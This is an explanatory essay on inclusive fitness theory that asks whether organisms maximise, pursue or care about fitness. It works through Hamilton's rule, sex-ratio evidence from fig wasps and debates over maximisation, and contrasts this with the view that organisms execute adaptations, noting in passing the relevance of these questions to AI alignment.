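# Do organisms care about inclusive genetic fitness?

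## What inclusive fitness is and what "optimising" it could mean

Natural selection makes some gene variants more common at the expense of others. A variant tends to spread when it leads its bearers, or their relatives, to leave more descendants. Biologists often summarise this by saying that organisms optimise for fitness, or for *inclusive fitness*, which is an individual's effect on the reproduction of itself and its relatives, with each effect weighted by relatedness. Humans evolved by the same process, yet the description fits them oddly. Couples all over the world use contraception. Few men volunteer as sperm donors, although a donor can father children whom other people will raise. Hardly anyone who has not studied the theory thinks about inclusive fitness. In what sense, if any, do humans optimise for fitness, want it or care about it?

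Researchers in several fields ask whether organisms care about inclusive fitness, for different reasons. Behavioural biologists want to predict what an animal will do, and assuming that it will do whatever best serves its inclusive fitness is simple and often fruitful. Researchers who study human behaviour have to account for enormous variation in mating and parenting, and *Evolutionary accounts of human behavioural diversity* (Brown, Dickins and colleagues, 2011) examines whether and how evolutionary theory can help. Evolutionary psychologists need to know whether to expect people to pursue descendants or to act on psychological mechanisms that used to produce them. Philosophers are interested because the answer bears on what it takes to have a goal. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, look to evolution as a case in which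 a blind optimising process produced minds, which may hint at what a trained mind might end up wanting. They usually write "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF, and often use it loosely to mean success in spreading one's genes.

### Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness

In the older and simpler sense, an individual's fitness is the number of its offspring that reach adulthood. This measure makes it hard to explain why an animal would give something up for another that isn't its offspring. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964) started from parental care, a sacrifice that nobody found puzzling. A gene that makes an animal look after its existing young, even if this reduces its survival and later fertility, can leave more copies than a rival gene without that effect, because each of the young has a one-half chance of carrying it. A full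 sibling also has a one-half chance of carrying the gene, a half-sibling one-quarter, and a first cousin one-eighth. These fractions are values of *r*, the coefficient of relatedness. A gene that makes an animal help any of these relatives can spread in the same way.

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the actor loses, *b* is the number of extra offspring a relative gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

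Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more than it otherwise would. Here *r* = 1/2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, so *rb* = 1.5, which exceeds *c*, and selection favours the behaviour. Counting gene copies gives the same result. The lost offspring would have carried a given gene of the actor's with probability 1/2. Each extra niece or nephew carries it with probability 1/4, so the three together carry 0.75 copies on average, a net gain of 0.25 copies, or half an offspring's worth. If the sibling raised only two more, the gain and loss would cancel. For selection to favour helping a half-sibling, the help must yield more than four extra offspring, and for a first cousin more than eight.

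Hamilton's rule concerns one behaviour, while inclusive fitness is a running total for an individual. To calculate it, Hamilton started with the number of the individual's own adult offspring and removed whatever part was due to help or harm from others. He then added the individual's effects on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by relatedness (*r*). *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) explains this as crediting each offspring to whoever caused it to exist, who may not be its parent. In a social insect colony, for example, the larvae are credited to the workers that rear them, although the queen laid the eggs.

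Both steps guard against counting an offspring twice. Suppose that the animal in the example would have raised four offspring unaided, gives up one to help its sibling, and gets one back because its own mother helps it. It ends with four, and its sibling has five instead of two. The animal's inclusive fitness is 3 + (1/2 × 3) = 4.5, not 4 + (1/2 × 5) = 6.5, because the offspring that the mother's help produced counts towards the mother's inclusive fitness, and the sibling would have had its first two anyway. Without the sacrifice, the animal's inclusive fitness would have been 4, and the difference is *rb* − *c*.

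Biologists can miscount inclusive fitness too. Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, correct one such mistake in an argument about begging chicks. A chick that begs for less food leaves each parent a benefit *B* to pass on to later broods. If the parents stay together, the later chicks are its full siblings, and the saving is worth 2*B* × 1/2 = *B* to it in inclusive fitness. If the parents separate and breed with new partners, the later chicks are half-siblings and the same saving is worth only *B*/2. So where parents often separate, selection should favour chicks that exaggerate their need. Two other biologists had objected that the total is the same either way, because separation replaces one set of full siblings with two sets of half-siblings. The totals are equal, but the chick's restraint did not cause the additional brood,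 so that brood should not be counted. A comparison across 60 bird species agrees with Levin and colleagues' version, in that chicks begged less honestly where their parents were more likely to separate or die.

Researchers have long and heatedly disputed how widely Hamilton's rule holds. Three critics wrote in 2010 that it "almost never holds"; defenders answered that it needs no restrictive assumptions. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, argue that both statements are correct, because the two camps mean different things by *b* and *c*. If the letters stand for the fixed payoffs of a particular kind of encounter, the rule is exact only when payoffs add up. If they stand for regression coefficients, which measure how fitness varies across a population with an individual's own genes and with its partners' genes, the rule is always true but predicts rather little. Most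 working biologists use a third, approximate version that assumes weak selection. The claim that evolved behaviour maximises inclusive fitness is separate from all three versions, and has its own conditions and critics.

### Selection raises a share, not a number

Summarising all this as "selection favours having many descendants" is a mistake that matters for nearly every argument about human beings.

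Suppose a population has 100 individuals with variant A and 100 with variant B, and each A individual leaves two offspring while each B individual leaves three. In the next generation, A has doubled to 200, but selection is removing it because its share has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. If the original 100 A individuals had instead left 90 offspring in total and the 100 B individuals had left 50, selection would be favouring A even though its numbers had fallen, because its share would have risen to about 64 per cent.

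Hamilton's equation for the change in a variant's frequency has this built in. In simplified notation it reads

Δ*p* = *p* (*R*_A − *R̄*) / *T̄*

where *p* is the variant's present frequency, *R*_A the average inclusive fitness that goes with it, *R̄* the average inclusive fitness of the whole population and *T̄* the population's average total output. The sign depends only on whether *R*_A lies above or below *R̄*. Total output sits in the denominator, where it affects the speed of the change and never its direction. The growth of the human population, taken alone, therefore tells us nothing about which variants within it are gaining.

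Relatedness, *r*, is also a comparison. One definition that Rubin (2024) gives in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* is the probability that a partner has the trait if the actor has it, minus the probability that the partner has it if the actor lacks it. She warns that *r* is not just the probability that two organisms share a gene. Suppose nine in ten individuals carry some variant, in a species with one copy of each gene. A carrier's full sibling has the variant with probability 0.95 and a non-carrier's with probability 0.45, so *r* is 0.5, the familiar value for full siblings. A stranger has it with probability 0.9 whether or not the actor does, so *r* is zero. Helping strangers at random benefits the variant and its rivals in proportion to how common they already are, so their frequencies do not change. This is why the large amount of DNA that all humans share does not make everyone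 kin in Hamilton's sense.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

One explanation for why a songbird flies south in autumn is that shortening days alter the level of a hormone in its brain. Another is that birds that left before winter outbred those that stayed. The first gives the *proximate* cause, which is the mechanism at work in the animal, and the second gives the *ultimate* cause, which is the reason selection kept that mechanism. Mayr's *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961) made this distinction standard, though others had drawn it before. In a later interview for Web of Stories, Mayr said that a full explanation of anything in biology needs both causes.

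The ultimate and proximate answers are complementary, as Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) argue in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*. They say that some evolutionary writing on human behaviour confuses the two. One of their examples, which the commentary *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?* also discusses, is a crying baby. The proximate explanation is that the baby is cold. The ultimate explanation is that babies cry to signal their needs, which doesn't imply that the baby has any thoughts about signalling.

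Confusing an evolutionary explanation with a motive is easier to miss when the example is an adult. "She feeds her child in order to spread her genes" presents a reasonable explanation of why the behaviour evolved as though it were her motive.

### Four readings of one phrase

"Optimises for fitness" invites the same slide, because the words can describe at least four different things.

| Reading | What the phrase describes | What would make it true |
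|---|---|---|
| Selection | A population over generations | Gene variants that raise fitness become more common |
| As-if | An organism's behaviour | The organism does what a fitness maximiser would do, whatever goes on inside it |
| Proxy | The goals and cues that drive the organism | It pursues or follows things that went with fitness in ancestral conditions |
| Intentional | The organism's reasons | It represents fitness and acts in order to raise it |

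Consider a mother feeding her child, and the sentence "in feeding the child, she is optimising for inclusive fitness".

On the selection reading, the sentence is a clumsy way of saying that variants that disposed mothers to feed their young left more copies than variants that did not, which is true. This claim is about a long line of ancestors, so nothing the woman does today can make it false. Nor does it imply that she feeds her child as well as possible. Birch makes this point more generally by treating inclusive fitness as a "criterion for improvement". Selection keeps or discards small mutations by this standard, but one can accept that and still doubt that organisms often come near the highest inclusive fitness possible.

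The as-if reading concerns what she does now. Hamilton predicted that an organism will tend to evolve behaviour such that it "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". In a companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton (1964) wrote that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness against its own according to relatedness. Hamilton was careful to write "appears" and "seem". Birch and Okasha explain why the fiction is useful. Inclusive fitness includes only effects that the actor causes, so a biologist can take the animal's place and ask, "How should I behave in order to maximize my expected inclusive fitness?" For a mother with one healthy child and enough food, the answer is to feed the child, and the sentence is true. If the child is adopted and unrelated to her, feeding it uses up her food without helping her kin, and the sentence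 is probably false. It may also be false when she feeds her own children, if she divides the food by who cries loudest and a maximiser would have divided it by how much each mouthful improves each child's chances.

On the proxy reading, the sentence describes what motivates her. A *proxy* is a cue or goal that tracked fitness in the *ancestral environment*, the conditions under which selection shaped the trait. Here it might be the child's cry, its face, its place in her home, or its wellbeing as she understands it. She wants the child fed, so the sentence is as true of the adoptive mother as of the biological one.

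Birds show how a proxy can take the place of a fitness calculation. Hamilton reports field observations that herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching and drive them off by the end of the first week, about when chicks begin to wander between nests. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise their own young within four days. Noddies never learn to, but they nest in trees, where a neighbour's chick can't walk in. The noddy seems to follow a rule something like "feed what is in the nest". If an experimenter put a stranger's chick in the nest, the noddy would feed it, still following the proxy but no longer acting as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness.

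On the intentional reading, the sentence is false of almost every mother who has ever lived, including the noddy, because it requires her to have some idea of fitness and to feed her child for the sake of fitness. Even a woman who longs for grandchildren doesn't meet this requirement, since she wants particular people to exist and flourish rather than wanting her effects on relatives, discounted by *r*, to exceed the population's average. The intentional reading would be true of an imagined geneticist who fed her son with precisely that aim, though the as-if reading might still be false of her if she had miscalculated.

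### What "care" adds

"Optimise" can describe a process that involves no mental states. One of Rubin's examples of biological altruism is a hybrid cotton plant that inherits a pair of gene variants that make it stunted and corky. It leaves no offspring, and so takes no space from members of its parent species. Rubin stresses that calling this "altruism" implies neither morality nor intention. When she describes the payoffs in a game-theoretic model as what the decision-maker "cares" about, she puts the verb in quotation marks, because in an evolutionary model the payoffs are only fitness.

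Without the quotation marks, "care" means something stronger. To care about something is to be in a state that is *about* it and that moves one to act on its behalf. A mother who cares about her child notices when it is ill, tries a second remedy when the first fails, gives up sleep for it, and is dismayed to learn that she has been feeding it the wrong thing. Philosophers disagree over which of these features are essential to caring, and over whether a creature must represent a goal in order to have one. Optimising in the selection sense cannot have these features, because a population is not in any such state, and the as-if reading deliberately leaves open whether the organism is in one.

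If the intentional reading were true, we could say that a mother cares about fitness, but it is almost always false. The proxy reading is compatible with any amount of caring, but what she cares about is her child. Anyone who says she also cares about fitness has to explain how caring about the child could count as caring about a quantity she has never heard of, and whether it would still count if the child were adopted.

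## The view that organisms behave as if they maximise inclusive fitness

Biologists who call an animal a fitness maximiser usually mean that it behaves as if it were maximising its fitness, not that it thinks about fitness. The philosopher Paternotte (2020) calls the idea that individuals maximise their inclusive fitness "probably the most widely believed maximisation claim in evolutionary theory". The idea has produced some remarkably exact predictions, but it rests on conditions that those who use it often leave unstated.

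### Why inclusive fitness and not some other quantity

Hamilton's rule doesn't establish the view by itself. The rule gives the condition under which a single gene variant will spread, but an animal's behaviour depends on very many variants that spread at different times. Hamilton inferred that a long series of variants, each replacing an older one and raising its bearers' inclusive fitness, would produce organisms whose behaviour as a whole looked aimed at high inclusive fitness.

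This inference works only if the quantity stays the right one while selection changes one trait after another. *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (Birch 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary history. Selection first improves a behaviour that benefits the animal itself, then increases the help it gives to relatives, and finally reduces the number of its own offspring it loses by helping. Inclusive fitness is the right quantity at all three stages. Counting only the animal's own offspring gives the wrong answer at the second stage, because the variants that spread then reduce that number, and counting only its relatives' offspring gives the wrong answer at the first and third.

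Fitness can also be measured by counting only an individual's own offspring, including those it has because others helped it. If helpers tend to live among other helpers, bearers of a helping variant also receive help, and so can average more offspring than non-bearers. Population geneticists often use this measure, and it predicts changes in gene frequency at least as well as inclusive fitness does. But an animal can't control this number, since the help it receives depends on what others do. The measure also doesn't suit a sterile worker ant, who has no offspring even though selection shapes how she feeds the larvae. The apparent goal of an animal's behaviour must be something the animal controls. Inclusive fitness meets this requirement by definition, because it counts only what the animal itself causes.

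Stuart West and Andy Gardner, two of the view's main defenders, argue in *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* (2013) that relatedness through common ancestry is special because it unites the interests of genes across the genome. A full sibling is as likely to share a variant at one place in the genome as at another, so helping a sibling serves all of an animal's genes about equally. By contrast, Birch's *Kin Selection* discusses Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its bearers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Two unrelated bearers share that gene but match elsewhere only by chance, so a variant elsewhere in the genome that blocked the costly help would tend to spread. Complex behaviour needs many genes working together, and on West and Gardner's account only common ancestry aligns their interests well enough to produce it. They also complain that critics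 of inclusive fitness have proposed no equally good account of what organisms should appear designed to maximise.

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, tried to turn Hamilton's inference into a theorem. His "Formal Darwinism" project proves links between an equation for how selection changes gene frequencies and a mathematical description, taken from economics, of an agent with a set of options and something to maximise. If every individual already takes its best available option, selection changes no gene frequencies, and no new variant that produced another of the options could spread. Conversely, if selection is changing no gene frequencies and no such variant could spread, every individual is taking its best option. Grafen's 2006 version makes inclusive fitness the thing maximised, and it covers uncertain outcomes and behaviour that depends on circumstances. Its claim is about an animal's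 whole set of responses, not single acts.

None of this requires the animal to know anything. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane recognised this in 1955, in a passage that Birch quotes. Haldane imagined a rare gene that makes its bearer jump into a river to save a child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. If the child is the bearer's own, rescues save five copies of the gene for each copy lost. Rescuing nephews saves two and a half copies for each one lost, and rescuing first cousins once removed loses more copies than it saves. Haldane had twice pulled people out of the water, and remarked that he "had no time to make such calculations". He concluded that such a gene could spread only in small groups, where most of the children within reach were close relatives. In such a group, a man who rescued any child he saw would have behaved much as if he had made the calculations.

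### Counting a wasp's sons

The best-known success of the as-if reading concerns the proportion of sons a mother should have. In most species, about half her offspring should be sons, because when one sex is scarce its members get more mates each, and parents who produce that sex gain. In 1967 Hamilton worked out what happens when mating is local, with *n* mothers laying their eggs together on one patch, the young mating there, and only the mated daughters leaving. A mother's sons then compete with one another for the same few females. If she is alone on the patch and one son can fertilise all her daughters, a second son is wasted.

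Let one mother produce a share *x* of sons while each of the others produces a share *y*, with equal numbers of eggs. Her success is the sum of two terms, one for the daughters she sends out and one for the females her sons have fertilised:

(1 − *x*) + [*x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*)] × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)]

The first bracket in the second term is her sons' share of all the males on the patch, and the second is the number of females there. Hamilton looked for the value at which no mother could gain by departing from what the rest were doing. Setting the slope with respect to *x* to zero, with *x* equal to *y*, gives

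share of sons = (*n* − 1) / 2*n*

With two mothers, the formula gives one quarter sons. Suppose each lays 20 eggs, 5 of them sons. Each mother then has 15 daughters, and her sons fertilise 15 of the 30 females, for a score of 30. If one mother alone switches to 4 or 6 sons, her score drops to about 29.8, and with 10 sons it drops to 26.7.

Here, "maximise" means only that each wasp makes the best reply to what the others do. The result can be worse for all of them than another arrangement that selection can't maintain. If both mothers laid a single son, each would score 38, which is much better than 30. Selection can't maintain this, because a mother who laid two sons against the other's one would score nearly 43.

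The prediction needs a small correction for wasps, because sons develop from unfertilised eggs and get all their genes from their mother, while daughters have genes from both parents. Where siblings often mate, a daughter's father is likely to be related to her mother, so daughters carry extra copies of their mother's genes through him. This makes daughters more valuable to the mother, relative to sons. If every patch has *n* mothers, the correction multiplies the predicted share of sons by (4*n* − 2)/(4*n* − 1).

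| Mothers on the patch | Share of sons, (*n* − 1)/2*n* | Share of sons with the wasp correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (just enough to fertilise the daughters) | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% |

Fig wasps suit the model unusually well. The mothers crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and die there, and their young mate inside before the daughters fly off, so a biologist can open a fig and count the mothers. Allen Herre did this with several species in Panama in the 1980s. The share of sons rose with the number of mothers, as the formula predicts. Among species compared at the same number of mothers, those with a history of more inbreeding had fewer sons, as the correction predicts. The fit was closest for the numbers of mothers that a species commonly meets. Wasps that could calculate fitness in any situation would have done equally well with unusual numbers,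 but selection can tune a response only to conditions that ancestors met often enough for it to matter.

The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs on fly pupae, follows the same pattern. *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* describes how a lone female lays just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, and how females lay a larger share of sons as more of them use the patch. Shuker and West (2004), in *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, found that a female relies chiefly on whether the hosts already have eggs on them. Other mothers leave eggs, so this cue is a good guide to how much competition her sons will face. Nothing in the wasp needs to correspond to *n*, let alone to inclusive fitness. The cue may also explain some of the variation in *Nasonia* sex ratios that the simple theory does not, and *Information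 constraints and the precision of adaptation* concludes that one has to study the mechanism of a behaviour to understand its adaptive value fully.

The more elaborate the theory becomes, the more information a perfect maximiser would need. In *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues list extensions of the theory that predict different sex ratios depending on when a female lays, how many eggs she lays compared with other females, and how closely she is related to them or to her mate. It would be surprising if a wasp could detect all of that. Across birds and wasps, parents' ability to predict their offspring's environment helps explain how their sex ratios have evolved. The wasp's body also imposes limits. In experiments reported in *A sex allocation cost to polyandry in a parasitoid wasp*, sons made up about one-tenth of the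 offspring of undisturbed *Nasonia* females, and about three-tenths when males harassed the females during laying.

Even so, the as-if reading passes a hard test here. It predicts a curve with no obvious rationale apart from fitness, and real animals come close to it. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* reports that organisms as distantly related as fig wasps and malaria parasites adjust their sex ratios in this way. Malaria parasites have no brain, so the adjustment doesn't require intellect.

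### Can a single animal be the maximiser?

The sex-ratio model treats each mother as free to choose her own share of sons while other mothers' shares stay fixed. In *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, Lehmann and Rousset (2019) find that biologists are not generally justified in treating animals this way.

Their argument starts from genes. A population is *uninvadable* if every mutant variant that might arise in it would die out. A mutant's long-run growth while it is still rare determines its fate. This growth is the average number of copies that each existing copy leaves per round of the life cycle. In an uninvadable population it never exceeds 1 for any mutant, so no alternative would do better than the prevailing behaviour. The prevailing behaviour therefore maximises a quantity that belongs to a lineage of gene copies spread over many bodies and generations.

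The growth figure is an average over the situations that copies of the variant are in. One copy may be in a queen and another in a worker, and a copy's neighbours may or may not carry the same variant. How common each situation is depends partly on what earlier bearers of the variant did. For example, a variant might make young animals settle close to where they were born and also help their neighbours. After a few generations, its bearers would live largely among other bearers, who would get most of the help. The variant would then spread partly because of where its earlier bearers settled. Some variants that affect migration, or the reshuffling of genes between generations, do not improve survival or reproduction in any given situation. They spread only because they change which situations their copies end up in.

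Lehmann and Rousset then regroup all these effects by the individual that causes them, as Hamilton did. This yields an inclusive fitness for each class of individual, such as workers or queens, and in an uninvadable population each class's behaviour maximises it, however strong selection is. This falls short of what behavioural ecologists want, because this inclusive fitness is an average over all of a mutant's bearers in a class, and finding its maximum means supposing that the behaviour changes in all of them at once. A worker who did something different today would change only her own behaviour, not what her ancestors did, which determined who lives around her. We can write down a quantity that each individual would appear to maximise, but only by pretending that the individual controls the circumstances it was born into. Lehmann and Rousset conclude that there is no general sense in which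 individuals are autonomous maximisers of their own inclusive fitness.

The view holds approximately when selection is weak. A mutant that behaves only slightly differently from the rest of the population hardly changes who lives next to whom, so relatedness can be treated as fixed, as Hamilton assumed in 1964. Under that assumption, each individual in an uninvadable population appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness, provided that the others do too. The proof doesn't cover animals that recognise kin by genetic cues. Lehmann and Rousset think the result vindicates ordinary practice in behavioural ecology, and point out that engineers landed people on the Moon using Newton's mechanics, which is also an approximation. They are more critical of Grafen's 2006 theorem, which on their reading excludes most social behaviour because it covers only behaviour whose effects don't depend on what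 other individuals are doing.

Lehmann and Rousset's analysis also affects how to read field data. Andrew Bourke reviewed studies that had measured *rb* − *c*, the net effect of a helpful act on inclusive fitness, and in 2014 reported only a weak tendency for it to be positive. Hamilton's theory gives no reason to expect a positive average if animals already help about as much as is best for their inclusive fitness, because a little more help should then bring no net gain. Lehmann and Rousset suggest that Bourke's figures may come from populations close to this equilibrium. They would look instead at *rb* alone, which stays above zero wherever benefits to relatives are part of the reason for the behaviour.

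### When two relatives' actions combine

A second difficulty arises when the effect of an act depends on what the recipient does. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, compare the outcome of selection with the outcome that game theory predicts for two rational players who each want to maximise inclusive fitness, measured as a player's own payoff plus *r* times the partner's. An altruist loses *c* and gives its partner *b*. If these effects are additive, altruism spreads exactly when rational players would choose it, which is when *rb* > *c*.

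Okasha and Martens then assume that when two altruists meet, each receives an additional amount *d*, as two hunters might if they can bring down larger prey together. Take *r* = 1/2, *b* = 10, *c* = 10 and *d* = 4.

| Partner | Actor | Actor's own payoff | Own payoff plus half the partner's | Grafen's 1979 payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Altruist | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Altruist | Selfish | 10 | 5 | 5 |
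| Selfish | Altruist | −10 | −5 | −3 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an altruistic partner, a player who wants inclusive fitness will be altruistic too, because 6 is more than 5. Two such players could therefore remain altruists indefinitely, but under selection altruism would disappear. In a population of altruists with a few selfish individuals, a relatedness of one half means that a selfish individual meets another selfish individual half the time and an altruist half the time, for an average payoff of 5. The altruists nearly always meet one another and get 4. With these payoffs, selfishness spreads until no altruists remain.

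The last column shows a quantity Grafen proposed in 1979, which does match selection. It is *r* times the payoff the actor would get if its partner acted the same way, plus (1 − *r*) times the payoff it gets given what the partner actually does. By this measure the selfish choice is better with either partner, and selfishness evolves. So the organisms in this model still behave as if they maximise something, though not inclusive fitness as Okasha and Martens measure it. They leave open whether the 1979 quantity would also match selection with larger groups or more realistic genetics.

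They also point out that in the simple case, where effects add up, an animal would act the same way whether it was maximising inclusive fitness, the 1979 quantity or various other quantities. Its behaviour therefore cannot show which of these it is "trying" to maximise, and the as-if reading can be true of an animal without establishing that inclusive fitness is its goal.

Okasha and Martens agree that "own payoff plus half the partner's" isn't what Hamilton defined as inclusive fitness, because it includes the benefits that the actor received from its partner. They show that this difference never changes the best choice when effects are additive. When effects aren't additive, there is no agreed way to remove those benefits, because the bonus *d* exists only when both animals act. Grafen himself wrote in 2006 that how to define inclusive fitness without additive effects "has not been settled".

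*Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* offers a different defence, arguing that one can rewrite any symmetric game as an additive one without altering the course of selection, if the payoffs may vary with how common each type is. This protects Hamilton's rule against the charge that it applies only to additive games, but it doesn't do much to show that organisms behave as if they maximise inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens say of a similar move that if a "goal" changes whenever gene frequencies change, the claim that organisms pursue it becomes trivial.

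### Improvement without optimality

The better defence is again weak selection, and Birch shows how it works with alarm calls. An animal that calls reveals its position to a predator, so it benefits less from other animals' calls. The value of a call then depends on whether the listener also calls, and inclusive fitness cannot credit that value to the caller alone. But suppose a mutant is only one percentage point more likely to call than the rest of the population. The benefit it gives a listener is proportional to 0.01. The complication arises only when the listener is also a mutant, and is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. For differences this small, we can ignore it and treat the caller as the sole cause of the benefit.

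Critics find the assumption of weak selection convenient, but Birch replies that Hamilton had an independent reason for it, which he took from the geneticist R. A. Fisher. A tiny random turn of a microscope's focusing knob has a nearly even chance of improving the picture, while a large turn has a much smaller chance because it will probably overshoot. By the same reasoning, complex adaptations should come mostly from mutations with small effects. Later work has complicated this argument, because small improvements are easily lost by chance, and H. Allen Orr showed that the early steps towards an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought, with small steps dominating nearer the optimum. Fisher's argument is therefore strongest for the final adjustments to a trait that already works well.

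Birch accepts all this but denies that biologists should *expect* animals to maximise inclusive fitness. Biologists can have a standard for judging each small step without knowing how many steps selection took or how close it came to the optimum. The environment may have changed too fast, useful mutations may have been lost by chance or never have arisen, and complicated interactions between genes can stop selection from reaching an optimum that seems reachable.

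Grafen is more optimistic. In 2014 he wrote that his theorems support "a very general expectation of something close to" maximisation, with exceptions in particular circumstances. Birch's objection is hard to answer. The theorems assume perfect inheritance without mutation, and without mutation no complex adaptation could accumulate. They also hold whatever the genetics of a trait, including genetics that would keep a population far from any optimum, so they can't be evidence that real populations reach their optima. The theorems do establish a relation between two descriptions, one of gene frequencies that aren't changing and one of individuals that couldn't increase their inclusive fitness by behaving differently.

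Allen et al. (2013), in *Limitations of Inclusive Fitness*, go further than Birch, arguing that the additive assumption fails for most evolutionary processes and that the claim to have found a universal design principle is unfounded. Birch accepts that there is no universal principle but keeps a limited one for traits that selection built up gradually. Birch treats the idea that genetic details won't get in the way as a working assumption, which researchers have to check for each trait they study. In the fig wasps, the assumption held up well for the numbers of mothers that a species often encounters and less well for other numbers.

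## The view that organisms carry out adaptations and do not pursue fitness

The fig wasps' sex ratios fit best in the conditions their ancestors often met, so the wasps seem to be following an inherited response rather than calculating a new one each time. Many researchers think the same is true of all animals, including people. In their view, an organism is an *adaptation-executer*. It runs the mechanisms that selection built in its ancestors, whether or not those mechanisms now raise its fitness.

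The view developed from a dispute about how to study human beings. From the late 1970s, a group of anthropologists and biologists tested the idea that evolved tendencies lead people to do whatever maximises their inclusive fitness in their circumstances. They tested it largely by counting children. William Irons stated the hypothesis in 1979, and Paul Turke and Richard Alexander defended work of this kind. Donald Symons, an anthropologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the school "Darwinian anthropology" and argued that it measured the wrong thing.

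### Adaptation and adaptiveness

A trait is *adaptive* if it raises the fitness of those who have it now. It is an *adaptation* if selection shaped it in the past to do some job. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that Darwinian anthropologists confused the two. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it raises anyone's fitness today. Conversely, people who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but humans have not evolved a mechanism specifically for detecting trucks. They use general mechanisms for seeing and moving, which a researcher would learn about from experiments on perception rather than from birth records.

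Offspring counts can also be misleading. Even if fever fights infection, people with the highest fevers may leave fewer children than people with no fever, because those without fever were never ill. A benefit too small for any field study to detect can matter a great deal over evolutionary time. Where a design is obvious, counting offspring adds nothing. The lens of the eye is plainly built to focus light on the retina, and comparing the fertility of people with good and bad lenses could not undermine that evidence.

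Symons's most telling case is the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. R. C. Bailey, who studied them, knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day to get a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, even though wealthier Efe men were more likely to obtain wives. Symons isn't puzzled by this, because nothing in evolutionary theory implies that smoking should be adaptive, whereas someone who expects behaviour to be adaptive has to look for a hidden benefit. He thinks the drugs can help researchers learn about the brain chemistry they act on.

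Symons also rejects the idea that a brain could run on a general instruction to maximise fitness. The biologist Robin Dunbar had suggested in 1988 that the varied social systems within a species might all express one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. Symons, following Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, replies that such a rule is "precisely what cannot exist". It would be like a chess program with only the rule "win", which gives no help in choosing a move. The analogy supports a weaker conclusion than he wants, because working chess programs do contain a measure of how good a position is, along with a great deal of machinery for finding moves that improve it. A desire for fitness could not be the whole of a mind, but the analogy leaves open whether it could be one part. It also doesn't explain why selection did not produce such a desire.

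### Past consequences and present inputs

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides 1990) gives the fullest statement of the argument from that year. An animal's genes are fixed at conception, and the selection that shaped them was over by then, so a behaviour's effect on fitness today cannot explain why the animal has the mechanism that produces it. Past selection produced a mechanism that still responds to certain inputs, wherever they now come from. Tooby and Cosmides write that the organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". If the resulting behaviour raises fitness, it does so because present conditions still resemble ancestral ones in the respects the mechanism depends on.

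Human ancestors who liked sweet food ate more fruit when calories were scarce, and left more descendants as a result. The genetic variants that spread built a sensor on the tongue and connected it to circuits that make a person want more of whatever they have just eaten. The sensor responds to sugar molecules, whether in fruit or ice cream, and does not detect how many children the eater will have.

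Tooby and Cosmides give an example involving the choice of a sexual partner. Children raised closely together from their earliest years tend to feel little sexual interest in one another later. Among ancestral hunter-gatherers, such children were often siblings, and the children of siblings are more likely to have inherited disorders, so being raised together was a good cue for whom to avoid as a mate. Unrelated children on Israeli kibbutzim grew up together in small groups and also ended up uninterested in one another, although they would have been suitable mates. A researcher who believed that people pursue fitness would have to ask how this avoidance increases their fitness. Tooby and Cosmides invent a mock answer, that strangers are easier to deceive than childhood companions, and point out that one can always invent another. They argue that whether the avoidance helps or harms anyone's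 fitness today is irrelevant to explaining it.

They accept that some psychological mechanisms steer behaviour towards a goal, a state of the world that the animal represents. The mistake is to suppose that the "goal" of evolution must be among these goals. They think people make this mistake because natural selection, like a mind, works by feedback. Hunger, ambition and parental love are adaptations too, although "executing adaptations" sounds mechanical. A woman who plans for years to have a child is executing adaptations while pursuing a goal, which is the child rather than her fitness.

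The term "adaptation-executers" became well known through Tooby and Cosmides's later work *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, borrowed it for the title of his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which brought the idea to many people who had never read evolutionary psychology. His main addition is a comparison with a screwdriver. A Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, even though its designer made it for turning screws. The designer's intention caused the screwdriver to exist but stayed in the designer's head, and the screwdriver itself contains only its shape. The user may have a different purpose, and the result, such as a slip or a cut hand, may match neither the designer's intention nor the user's.

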